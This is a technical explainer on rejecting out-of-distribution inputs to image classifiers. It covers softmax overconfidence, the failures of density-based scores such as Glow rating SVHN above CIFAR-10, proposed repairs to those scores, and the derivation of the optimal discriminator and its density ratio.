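# Rejecting inputs far from the training data with a discriminator score, and measuring the separation with AUROC

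## Why a classifier needs a way to refuse an input

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. It is trained on examples with known labels. The list has no entry for "something else", so a network trained to read handwritten digits labels even a picture of a shoe as a digit from 0 to 9. Out-of-distribution detection is the study of how a system can recognize and decline inputs that its training examples did not cover.

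A classifier often assigns a label with some confidence even when the input belongs to none of its classes. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports on a classifier trained on handwritten digits from MNIST and run on Fashion-MNIST, which has small gray pictures of clothes and shoes in the same format. The network's average confidence was 0.991 on digits and 0.654 on clothing. The second figure is lower, but still well above the 0.1 that blind guessing among ten digits would give, even though every digit is a wrong label for a piece of clothing.

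### What softmax confidence measures

The confidence figure comes from the softmax, the last step of nearly every classifier. For each class k the network computes a real number z_k, the logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts a classifier's logits into probabilities that are positive and add up to one. The largest probability is the softmax confidence, and its class is the classifier's answer. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so weak evidence for all ten digits and strong evidence for all ten can produce identical outputs. The exponential also magnifies small differences. Logits of 5, 2 and eight zeros give a confidence of 0.906, and doubling them all raises it to 0.997. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples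 in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the problem of high confidence on unfamiliar inputs to this fast growth. Their MNIST classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise and 92% on notMNIST, a set of printed letters.

Training does little to prevent this, because a network only learns what separates the classes it was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier can be confident in its prediction even if the airplane resembles neither animal.

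Hein and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, and the confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have the same linear part in a region.

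Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but an experiment tested the construction on them anyway. It scaled up noise images until the confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 1.5 for the MNIST network and 8.1 for one trained on color photographs. After the pixels were moved back into the permitted range, confidence stayed above 95% on 98.7% of the images for the MNIST network and 99.9% for the other. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, outputs depend on distances to training points, and the probabilities approach equality far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later obtained a similar guarantee for ReLU networks by adding an extra class that dominates the others far from the data.

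### Scores, thresholds and abstention

Hendrycks and Gimpel's main finding was that softmax confidence is far too high on unrelated images but tends to be even higher on genuine test images. It can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even when it is useless as a probability. This ranking lets it serve as a score, a number given to each input, with higher values meaning more like the training data. (Some papers, including the one on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark discussed below, reverse the scale.) The system outputs the classifier's label if the score is at or above a threshold, and abstains otherwise. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) formalizes abstention as one additional output beside the ordinary labels, and traces the idea back to work from 1970.

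Researchers often set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of inputs from the training distribution, then measure the share of foreign inputs that it also accepts, called FPR95. At that threshold, Hein and colleagues' digit classifier accepted 12.1% of the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST as digits. Softmax confidence does much worse on harder images. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found an average FPR95 above 60% for softmax confidence and closely related scores. AUROC measures the ranking without fixing a threshold, as the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random foreign one.

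Changing the confidence threshold does not always help. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) reports that a network trained on MNIST digits gave the highest possible confidence to some handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Any threshold that rejected those characters would also reject every digit.

### Far, near and shifted inputs

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Some OOD inputs resemble the training data much more than others. The usual example is a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For this classifier, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, class random noise and SVHN, a set of house numbers, as far-OOD because they are unrelated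 to the task. They class CIFAR-100 as near-OOD because it has the same kind of photograph but different classes. They consider near-OOD inputs more likely to cause fatal errors. For example, an image of a new disease will look much like the images a diagnostic system was trained on.

In Hein and colleagues' experiment, confidence was higher on inputs far from the training data than on inputs near it, although one would expect it to fall steadily with distance. The table compares their ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a second one, trained on batches that were half noise, with a loss that pushed its outputs on noise toward equal probabilities.

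| Test images | Average confidence, ordinary training | FPR95, ordinary training | Average confidence, trained with noise | FPR95, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 0.949 | – | 0.946 | – |
| Noise (far-OOD) | 0.825 | 81.8% | 0.100 | 0.0% |
| SVHN (far-OOD) | 0.800 | 78.3% | 0.327 | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) | 0.764 | 71.5% | 0.761 | 72.0% |

Training with noise fixed the problem for noise, as expected, because the test noise was generated the same way. It also helped considerably with house numbers, but it did nothing for CIFAR-100. The noise results in the first column are less general than they look, because they depend on the type of noise and on the network. This noise was smoothed to look more like natural images, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network separated plain Gaussian noise from photographs quite well.

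The line between near-OOD and far-OOD data is partly a convention. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark suite, puts Fashion-MNIST in the near group for MNIST because both show a gray shape on a similar background, although a shoe is unrelated to reading digits. The suite's second version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), sorts the OOD sets for ImageNet by how badly existing detectors do on them, so for those sets the finding that near-OOD is harder is true by construction.

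Covariate shift is a change in conditions, such as blur, odd lighting or a different camera, that leaves the content unchanged. Under a strict definition of OOD, a blurred photograph of a dog is OOD if the training photographs were sharp. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless count it as ID, because the classifier ought to recognize the dog. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues instead that a detector should flag shifted inputs because they can make a network unreliable. But flagging too freely can reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a broad set of outside images, its accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10%. Given the disagreement, it is safest to call such inputs covariate-shifted rather than silently count them as ID or OOD.

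The experiments in this field draw on a small stock of image collections:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, gray; 60,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes; same format and size as MNIST |
| notMNIST | Letters in printed typefaces |
| EMNIST | An extension of MNIST to handwritten letters |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters from many alphabets |
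| Ambiguous-MNIST | Synthetic digits made by blending two digits, so that more than one label is plausible |
| Dirty-MNIST | MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST combined |
| CIFAR-10 | Small color photographs in ten classes; 50,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| CIFAR-100 | The same size and format, in 100 classes |
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other corruptions at several strengths |
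| SVHN | House numbers cropped from street photographs |
| ImageNet | About 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes |
| Tiny ImageNet | A reduced ImageNet with small images and fewer classes |
| LSUN, SUN, Places365 | Photographs of scenes, such as classrooms |
| Textures | 5,640 images of surface patterns |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces |
| Cityscapes | Street scenes photographed from a car |

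### Three reasons to refuse

An input can be unsuitable for an automatic answer because it does not belong to the task, or because it belongs but is unfamiliar or ambiguous. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) uses a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images to show why these distinctions matter.

Suppose a classifier makes diagnoses from ultrasound images. If someone gives it an image that is not an ultrasound, it should make no prediction and raise an alert. If the image is an ultrasound but the patient has an implant of a kind that was rare in the training data, the classifier may mistake the implant for something relevant to the diagnosis. A human expert would not be confused, so the classifier should pass the image to one, and the expert's label can be used in the next round of training. Finally, an ordinary image may not contain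 enough information for even an expert to make a diagnosis. In that case a probability is a proper answer, and the patient can use it to decide on further tests.

Weiss and colleagues define an input as truly ambiguous when more than one class has a nonzero probability of being correct for it. This depends on the problem and not on the network, so a handwritten digit halfway between 4 and 9 is ambiguous however good the network is. If a poorly trained network splits its probability evenly between 7 and 1 on a clear 7, that is a network error.

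Hendrickx and colleagues use a coarser division. Novelty rejection covers inputs too dissimilar to the training examples, including both the stray image and the implant. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the classifier cannot recover the right label, either because the classes overlap or because the model is too simple. A score that measures resemblance to the training data suits novelty rejection. It may not be low for an ambiguous digit, which may be typical of the process that produced the training set.

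### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The literature usually describes these cases with two terms. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, comes from what the model has not learned. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, comes from noise or overlap in the data. More data would remove only epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to both.

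Training several networks on the same data gives a way to estimate each part. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, and it splits as follows:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between them

If one network is certain an image is a 3 and another is certain it is an 8, their average is an even split, and all the uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from their disagreement. If both networks output an even split, they agree and the uncertainty is aleatoric. A single softmax output of one half each could come from either situation. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) add in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for in-distribution (ID) inputs. A shoe has no true distribution over the digits, so the softmax entropy they measured on Fashion-MNIST was arbitrary.

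More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it includes the right kind of input. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two types of input. Every training example is of type 0, and its label is a coin flip. The label of a type 1 input equals a hidden bit that has no effect on type 0. The uncertainty about type 1 is epistemic, yet no amount of type 0 data reduces it, while a single type 1 example reveals the hidden bit and removes it completely. Similarly, training a digit classifier on another million handwritten digits would do little to help it handle images of shoes. Aleatoric uncertainty can also be reduced by measuring an additional feature, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. For example, a recording of the pen's movement might show whether the writer meant a 4 or a 9.

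Disagreement between networks is a limited test for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters and its measured epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though OOD inputs are as common as before. Young proves that under some forms of training, disagreement within an ensemble falls to zero although the true epistemic uncertainty does not. Both arguments concern limiting cases, and ensembles often do well on benchmarks, but neither epistemic nor aleatoric uncertainty directly measures how much an input resembles the training data.

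### Generative models and discriminators

A more direct approach is to model the inputs themselves. A generative model learns, without needing labels, what the images in a collection are like, usually well enough to produce new ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes three families of generative models used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Autoencoders compress an image and reconstruct it, in the hope that unfamiliar images will be reconstructed badly. Autoregressive and flow-based models compute a probability density for each image, and that density or its logarithm can serve as a score. The third family is generative adversarial networks (GANs).

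A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image from either the training set or the generator and estimates the probability that it came from the training set. One training step adjusts the discriminator to tell the two sources apart, and the next adjusts the generator so that its images receive higher estimates. As the generator improves, the discriminator has to rely on finer differences. Salehi and colleagues warn that the process is unstable and prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image.

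People usually build a GAN for its generator and discard the discriminator after training. But the discriminator gives any image a number, higher for images that look like training data, which can serve as a discriminator score. It can also be trained without a generator, since its negatives, the examples it should reject, can be noise or real photographs of other things instead of generated images. A discriminator that filters inputs before they reach the classifier is what Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector. It works with any classifier without changing it, but because it doesn't use the classifier's output, it can't account for where the classifier tends to make mistakes.

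## Density as the score: rejecting inputs a generative model finds improbable

Density-based rejection trains a generative model on the same images as the classifier, computes log p(x) for each new input x, and abstains when log p(x) falls below a threshold. The reasoning is that the classifier saw few training examples where the density is low, so its answers there deserve little trust. The usual reference for this rule is Bishop (1994), *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which examined how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of a network's output, and tested a measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines.

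A density is not a probability. It is probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed 1, and only its integral over a region is a probability. For images, researchers usually report it in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of pixel values in the image, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Fewer bits mean a higher density, so this scale runs in the opposite direction to a score.

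### The premise behind the rule

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible test ranks inputs by the ratio of the training data's density to the foreign inputs' density, p_ID(x) / p_OOD(x). Ranking by p_ID alone gives the same order only if p_OOD is constant. The density score therefore implicitly assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the input space, an interpretation that Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, trace to Bishop's paper. Under this assumption, the score is equivalent to an ideal discriminator with uniform noise as its negatives.

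Real foreign inputs rarely look like images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values. Those images look like static, whereas a photo of a house number has smooth areas and soft edges, as most photographs do.

Whether a density is evenly spread also depends on how the image file encodes brightness. Squaring pixel values between 0 and 1 loses no information, but it changes the density at a value x by a factor of 1/(2x). The density rises where squaring moves values closer together and falls where it moves them apart. It doubles at 0.25 and stays the same at 0.5. These factors multiply over the whole image, so the log density of an image with every pixel at 0.25 rises by one bit per dimension relative to that of an image with every pixel at 0.5, even though neither picture has changed.

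Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the density is positive everywhere, then for almost any ranking of the inputs there is a continuous, reversible encoding under which a perfect density model produces that ranking. One of their examples is a picture made of black pixels with a few white specks. The black pixels are about a thousand times as common, but they vary over a thousand times as much of the color space, so both kinds have the same density. A rule that rejects low-density inputs therefore accepts the white specks and flags one shade of dark gray. A ratio of two densities does not depend on the encoding, because a new encoding multiplies both by the same factor.

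### House numbers score higher than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that the rule can fail badly on ordinary images. Their main experiments used Glow, a flow-based model. A flow maps each image reversibly to a point in a space where the density is a simple Gaussian. The model's exact density for the image is the Gaussian density at that point, corrected for how much the map stretches or squeezes volume around the image.

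| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension (lower = higher density) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles assigns house numbers a log-density 1.075 bits per dimension higher than it assigns CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 dimensions that comes to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number gets roughly 10^994 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. A threshold high enough to reject most of the house numbers would also reject most of the CIFAR-10 images.

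The same failure occurred in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates images from a compressed code. Glow models trained on CelebA and ImageNet also gave SVHN a higher density than their own data, but a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher density throughout. Images of a single color had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

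Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, measured the failure on single images. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.16, below the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. The same score reached 0.88 against CelebA faces, so it does not fail on every far-OOD dataset. The failure also occurs without a deep network, since a multivariate Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels had an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN.

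A Gaussian's log density falls with squared distance from the mean, after adjusting for the spread of the data in each direction. If two datasets have the same mean, the one that varies less therefore gets the higher average log density. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values and that SVHN varies less around them. They approximated Glow's log density with a quadratic function. For a version of Glow whose volume correction is the same for every image, the approximation gives SVHN the higher average whatever values the trained parameters take, and that version did so in the experiment. Moving pixel values toward middle gray, which reduces their variance, raised the density of both datasets.

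### A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions

In many dimensions, the region where density is highest can contain almost none of the probability. For example, if each of 1,000 coordinates follows an independent standard normal distribution, the density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin. But r² is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so it has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √2000, about 45. Samples therefore lie about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin, give or take 0.7. The chance that a sample falls within 25 of the origin is less than 1 in 10^20.

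In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density is highest at the origin, but most samples lie about 31.6 away from it. A thin shell at radius r has a volume proportional to r^999, which grows fast enough to outweigh the falling density until r reaches about 31.6. The origin has e^500, or about 10^217, times the density of an ordinary sample, but there is so little volume near it that the distribution would practically never produce a sample there. Any density threshold that accepts some samples must therefore also accept the origin.

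### Competing explanations

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that house numbers are in a similar position to the origin. The typical set of a distribution contains the samples whose log density is close to average. If H is the entropy, which is the average of −log p(x), an input x belongs to the typical set when

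| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε

for some small ε. In the Gaussian example this is a shell around radius 31.6. House numbers could have a high density under a CIFAR-10 model yet lie outside its typical set, in a region with very little total probability. That would explain why the model never generates them. The Gaussian is a favorable case, however. Wang and colleagues point out that the known theorems on this kind of concentration cover special classes of distribution, and that natural images need not belong to any of them.

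Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, look instead at the foreign images. For images from any distribution Q, the average log density under a model p is

average of log p(x) = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q)

KL(Q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the model fits Q and is zero when the fit is perfect. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which is low when its images are simple and predictable. Simple images can therefore have a higher average log density than the training images even when the model fits them poorly. Suppose the training distribution is a standard normal, the model matches it perfectly, and Q is a normal distribution with the same mean and half the standard deviation. Per dimension, the poor fit lowers Q's average log density by 0.318, but its lower entropy raises it by 0.693, so Q's average is 0.375 higher than that of the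 training distribution.

The Glow figures allow a rough estimate of both terms for real images. SVHN house-number images require 2.057 bits per dimension under a model trained on SVHN and 2.389 under one trained on CIFAR-10, so training on the wrong dataset adds about 0.33 bits. CIFAR-10 images require 3.464 bits under their own model, about 1.4 more than SVHN images do under theirs. This difference, which reflects the greater simplicity of SVHN images, is about four times the increase from training on the wrong dataset.

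Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, help explain why the penalty is so small. They trained two models on CIFAR-10: an ordinary PixelCNN and a restricted version that used only pixels at most three rows or columns away. The restricted model produced images with no recognizable content, but both models scored 2.13 bits per dimension on house numbers. On CIFAR-10, the restricted model was only slightly worse, at 3.25 bits against 3.12. Most of the density evidently comes from local smoothness and texture, which house numbers share with photographs.

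Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the models estimate density incorrectly. They suggest that one could sample images from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 forever without getting a house number. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a perfect model would reject them all.

A small error in the model can reverse the ranking. Suppose the training distribution is uniform over a million images, and there are 100 foreign images. A perfect model gives each training image a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each foreign image zero. Suppose another model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability from the training images to the foreign images, spreading it evenly. Each foreign image then gets 10⁻⁶ and each training image slightly less, so every foreign image outranks every training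 image and the AUROC is 0. Yet the model generates a foreign image only once in 10,000 draws on average, and its average log probability on the training distribution falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. Checking the model's samples or its likelihood on test data would not expose the problem.

They also argue against the typical-set explanation, which requires that the CIFAR-10 distribution could produce a house number, however rarely. If the two distributions overlap in this way, no test can separate them perfectly, although people easily tell them apart. Overlap would also allow a wrong model to separate them better than the right one. To demonstrate this, they treated an existing Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second Glow briefly on 40,000 of its samples. Against CelebA, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the poorer copy had 0.98.

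Their last objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for 100 tosses consists of sequences with about 75 heads. It excludes the all-heads sequence, even though that is the most probable single sequence, about 850 billion times as probable as any given sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those 75-head sequences with all-heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high total probability are therefore no reason to call all-heads out-of-distribution.

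Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concede that the assumption that CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh object that adding even the slightest noise to either dataset would make its density positive everywhere. That is true, but the density could still be tiny, and such slight noise gives no reason to expect SVHN images to receive higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that a poor fit may be part of the problem, because without overlap a perfect model would have an infinite KL term on SVHN, and no one observes this.

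| Explanation | Would a perfect model still fail? | Which foreign images should score too high? | What should help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sets | Yes | Those in dense regions with little total probability | Rejecting unusually high densities as well as low ones |
| Low entropy | Yes, if the distributions overlap | Those simpler than the training images | Comparing the density with one from a general image model |
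| Model error | No, if they do not overlap | Those on which the model misplaces probability, especially small sets | A model that puts less density outside the data |

The one-way pattern between CIFAR-10 and SVHN fits the entropy explanation well. It does not rule out model error, because a little misplaced probability raises density most when it falls on a small set of simple images. Both explanations can hold, with simplicity determining which images receive high density and model error explaining why the model does not lower that density enough when the images are unlike its training data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found that a PixelCNN++ could learn to give particular OOD images a low density while keeping a high likelihood on its own data. This shows that the architecture can rank images better, but it does not refute the typical-set account. Under that account too, the region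 around those images holds almost no probability, so its density can change with little effect on the likelihood of the model's own data.

### Repairs to the density score

The simplest fix is to reject inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues estimates H from the training images, then measures how far the average of −log p(x) over a batch of new images is from H. It sets the threshold using resampled batches of held-out images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches.

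Batches are a problem if the score is used to protect a classifier, because inputs arrive one at a time and may come from different sources. The test also relies on a difference in average density. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. For Glow trained on CelebA, both CIFAR datasets had nearly the same densities as the faces, so no threshold on density could separate the CIFAR images from the faces.

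Another approach is to replace the uniform distribution in Bishop's rule with something more realistic. A likelihood ratio subtracts the log density under a second, more general model:

score(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_general(x)

Applying the formula for average log density to both terms cancels the entropy of the incoming images, so simple images lose their automatic advantage. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem recount that different groups have trained the second model on randomly perturbed training images or on millions of unrelated ones. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh use their restricted model as the second model, which removes the contribution of local texture from the score. From the figures above, the average score is then 0.13 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, 0.02 for CelebA and 0.00 for SVHN, so the training distribution has the highest average.

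A complexity correction uses an image compressor such as PNG as the general model. An ideal compressor would store an image in about −log₂ p(x) bits, so the file size can stand in for a density. The score adds the compressed size to the log density, so a nearly blank image, which has a small file, gains little from the correction. Wang and colleagues compared this correction with the plain density and with a two-sided version, which scores an image by how close its log density is to the median for the training distribution. They also proposed a white-noise test, which subtracts from each pixel the value predicted from earlier pixels and checks whether the remainders are correlated. For images like the training data, the remainders should be uncorrelated.

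The table gives their AUROC values for single images. The generative model was PixelCNN++, except when the training data was Tiny ImageNet, in which case it was the related PixelSNAIL.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Density | Two-sided density | Complexity correction | White-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
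| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

No score is best on every pair of datasets. The complexity correction is nearly perfect for CelebA but worse than chance for Tiny ImageNet against CIFAR-10. The two-sided score corrects the plain density's failures on every pair involving SVHN, but does somewhat worse on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the plain density already worked. Wang and colleagues also ran the white-noise test with a simple linear model in place of the deep network, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Correlations between pixels are therefore enough to separate these two datasets, so success on this pair does not show that a model has learned what a horse or a truck looks like.

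In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) change the model instead of the score. A flow usually maps all its training images to a single Gaussian distribution. If the images form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers, a continuous map has to stretch one Gaussian over both, and some of the density ends up in the gap between them. Kamoi and Kobayashi use a mixture prior, which gives each cluster its own Gaussian, and they assign images to the Gaussians before training, by label or with a clustering algorithm.

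In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, points in the gap had an average log density of −4.87 under an ordinary flow, not far below the −3.25 of the training distribution. A mixture prior lowered it to −40.11. For Glow trained on the trousers and sneakers of Fashion-MNIST, the mixture prior lowered the average log density of MNIST digits from −1,372 to −2,680. The gap between clusters cannot fully explain the high densities, because models trained on trousers alone or on sneakers alone still gave digits a much higher density than the mixture model did. The method also needs more mixture components as the data becomes more varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on small subsets of each dataset.

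Each repair works on some datasets and fails on others for a general reason. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that essentially any score computed from a single input does no better than chance on some foreign distributions. For example, suppose the score is the density under a two-dimensional Gaussian. We can create a foreign distribution by moving each sample along its circle of equal density until all the samples lie on one diagonal line. Each sample keeps its original density under the Gaussian, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can detect the change. Any claim that a score works therefore has to specify which foreign inputs it is meant to reject.

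### Density over learned features

Density can also be measured on a classifier's learned features instead of on pixels. These features discard much of the texture that dominates a pixel density. Mukhoti and colleagues test this approach on Dirty-MNIST, among other datasets. Another example is SDIM-logit, which Wang (2020) introduced in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*.

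SDIM-logit leaves a trained classifier unchanged and adds a small network on top of its logits. This network turns the logits into features and models each class as a Gaussian in that feature space. Training raises the density of an example under its correct class and lowers it under the others, while another part of the loss helps the features retain information about the logits. To classify an input, SDIM-logit picks the class with the highest density, but it rejects the input if that density is below the class's threshold. Wang sets each threshold at the first percentile of the densities of correctly classified training images.

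For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, this rule rejected 98.4% of SVHN images with one network architecture and 98.5% with another. Softmax confidence, by comparison, let most of SVHN through in Hein and colleagues' experiment. The rule also rejected about 4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, more than the 1% that a first-percentile threshold might suggest. The threshold came from training images that the classifier had labeled correctly, and new images tend to fit a trained model less well.

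The rule is much less selective on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. At the mildest level, one of the two classifiers was right on 87.6% of images without rejection. With rejection, it abstained on 29.9% and was right on 97.9% of the rest, so it answered correctly on 68.6% of all the images. For about 19% of all the images, it abstained when it would have been right. At the most severe level, where its accuracy without rejection was 54.1%, it abstained on 67.6%.

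When the density is computed on features, a foreign input that produces ordinary logits, like the airplane with a cat-like feature, will also get an ordinary density. A high rejection rate on house numbers is also weak evidence that the method will reject new kinds of animal or vehicle.

### GAN generators and diffusion models

A GAN's generator produces images without calculating a density for them. If the images are realistic and varied, that may suggest the generator has captured the training distribution. If it has, an input's distance from the closest image it can generate would make a good score. Friedman and Weiss (2024) tested this idea in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* by searching for the random input that brought the generator's output closest to each test image.

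The search worked well on images the generator had produced. On its training images, the remaining error was typically about ten times as large, and the closest output was often a realistic picture of a different bird. When generating herons, StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN, could come about as close to photographs of sports cars as to those of herons. It came even closer to single-color images and some house numbers. Most of the GANs did worse than chance at detecting house numbers and single-color images as OOD.

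Distance doesn't measure how often the generator produces images near a given point, so Friedman and Weiss also estimated a density for generators, though not for discriminators. They treated each generated image as the center of a small Gaussian cloud and averaged over the generator's random inputs. This is a simplified model of image noise, and the calculation gives only an approximate lower bound on the density. The results still followed the pattern seen in flows. The heron generator gave house numbers a higher density than new photographs of herons, and among photographs it gave higher densities to those with large flat areas. The typicality test also failed, because the training images fell outside the typical set for every GAN they studied, and house numbers were sometimes closer to it.

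Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, fit image data much more closely. In the same comparison, the diffusion model DDPM++ needed 2.99 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, against 3.35 for Glow and 7.27 for StyleGAN-XL. As the example with a million training images shows, a better fit does not guarantee better rejection, because the errors that matter may hardly affect the average. A diffusion model can also score an input without a density, by removing noise added to the input and measuring how closely the result matches the original. The reconstruction results for GANs suggest checking this score for the same weakness, since a plain image may be easy to restore whatever the model was trained on.

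## What a discriminator score measures

A density score ignores the distribution of the foreign inputs, so it uses only one of the two densities in the ratio that gives the best ranking. A discriminator's output depends on an estimate of how common inputs like x are in the training data relative to the negatives, which it learns without modeling either density.

### The best possible discriminator

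Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x came from the training data. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log D(x) for a training image and −log(1 − D(x)) for a negative. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 for a training image and 2.303 for a negative.

Suppose there are equal numbers of training images and negatives, with densities p_data(x) and p_neg(x). The contribution of a particular input x to the average loss is then proportional to

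−p_data(x) log D(x) − p_neg(x) log(1 − D(x))

If the network is flexible enough to set its output at each x independently, we can minimize each contribution separately. The derivative with respect to D(x) is zero when p_data(x) / D(x) = p_neg(x) / (1 − D(x)), which gives

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_neg(x))

Goodfellow et al. (2014) proved this in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced GANs. Their negatives came from a generator, but the derivation works for any negatives. If 300 training images and 100 negatives fall in a small region of the input space, the best output there is 0.75.

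Rearranging the formula gives the density ratio:

D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p_data(x) / p_neg(x)

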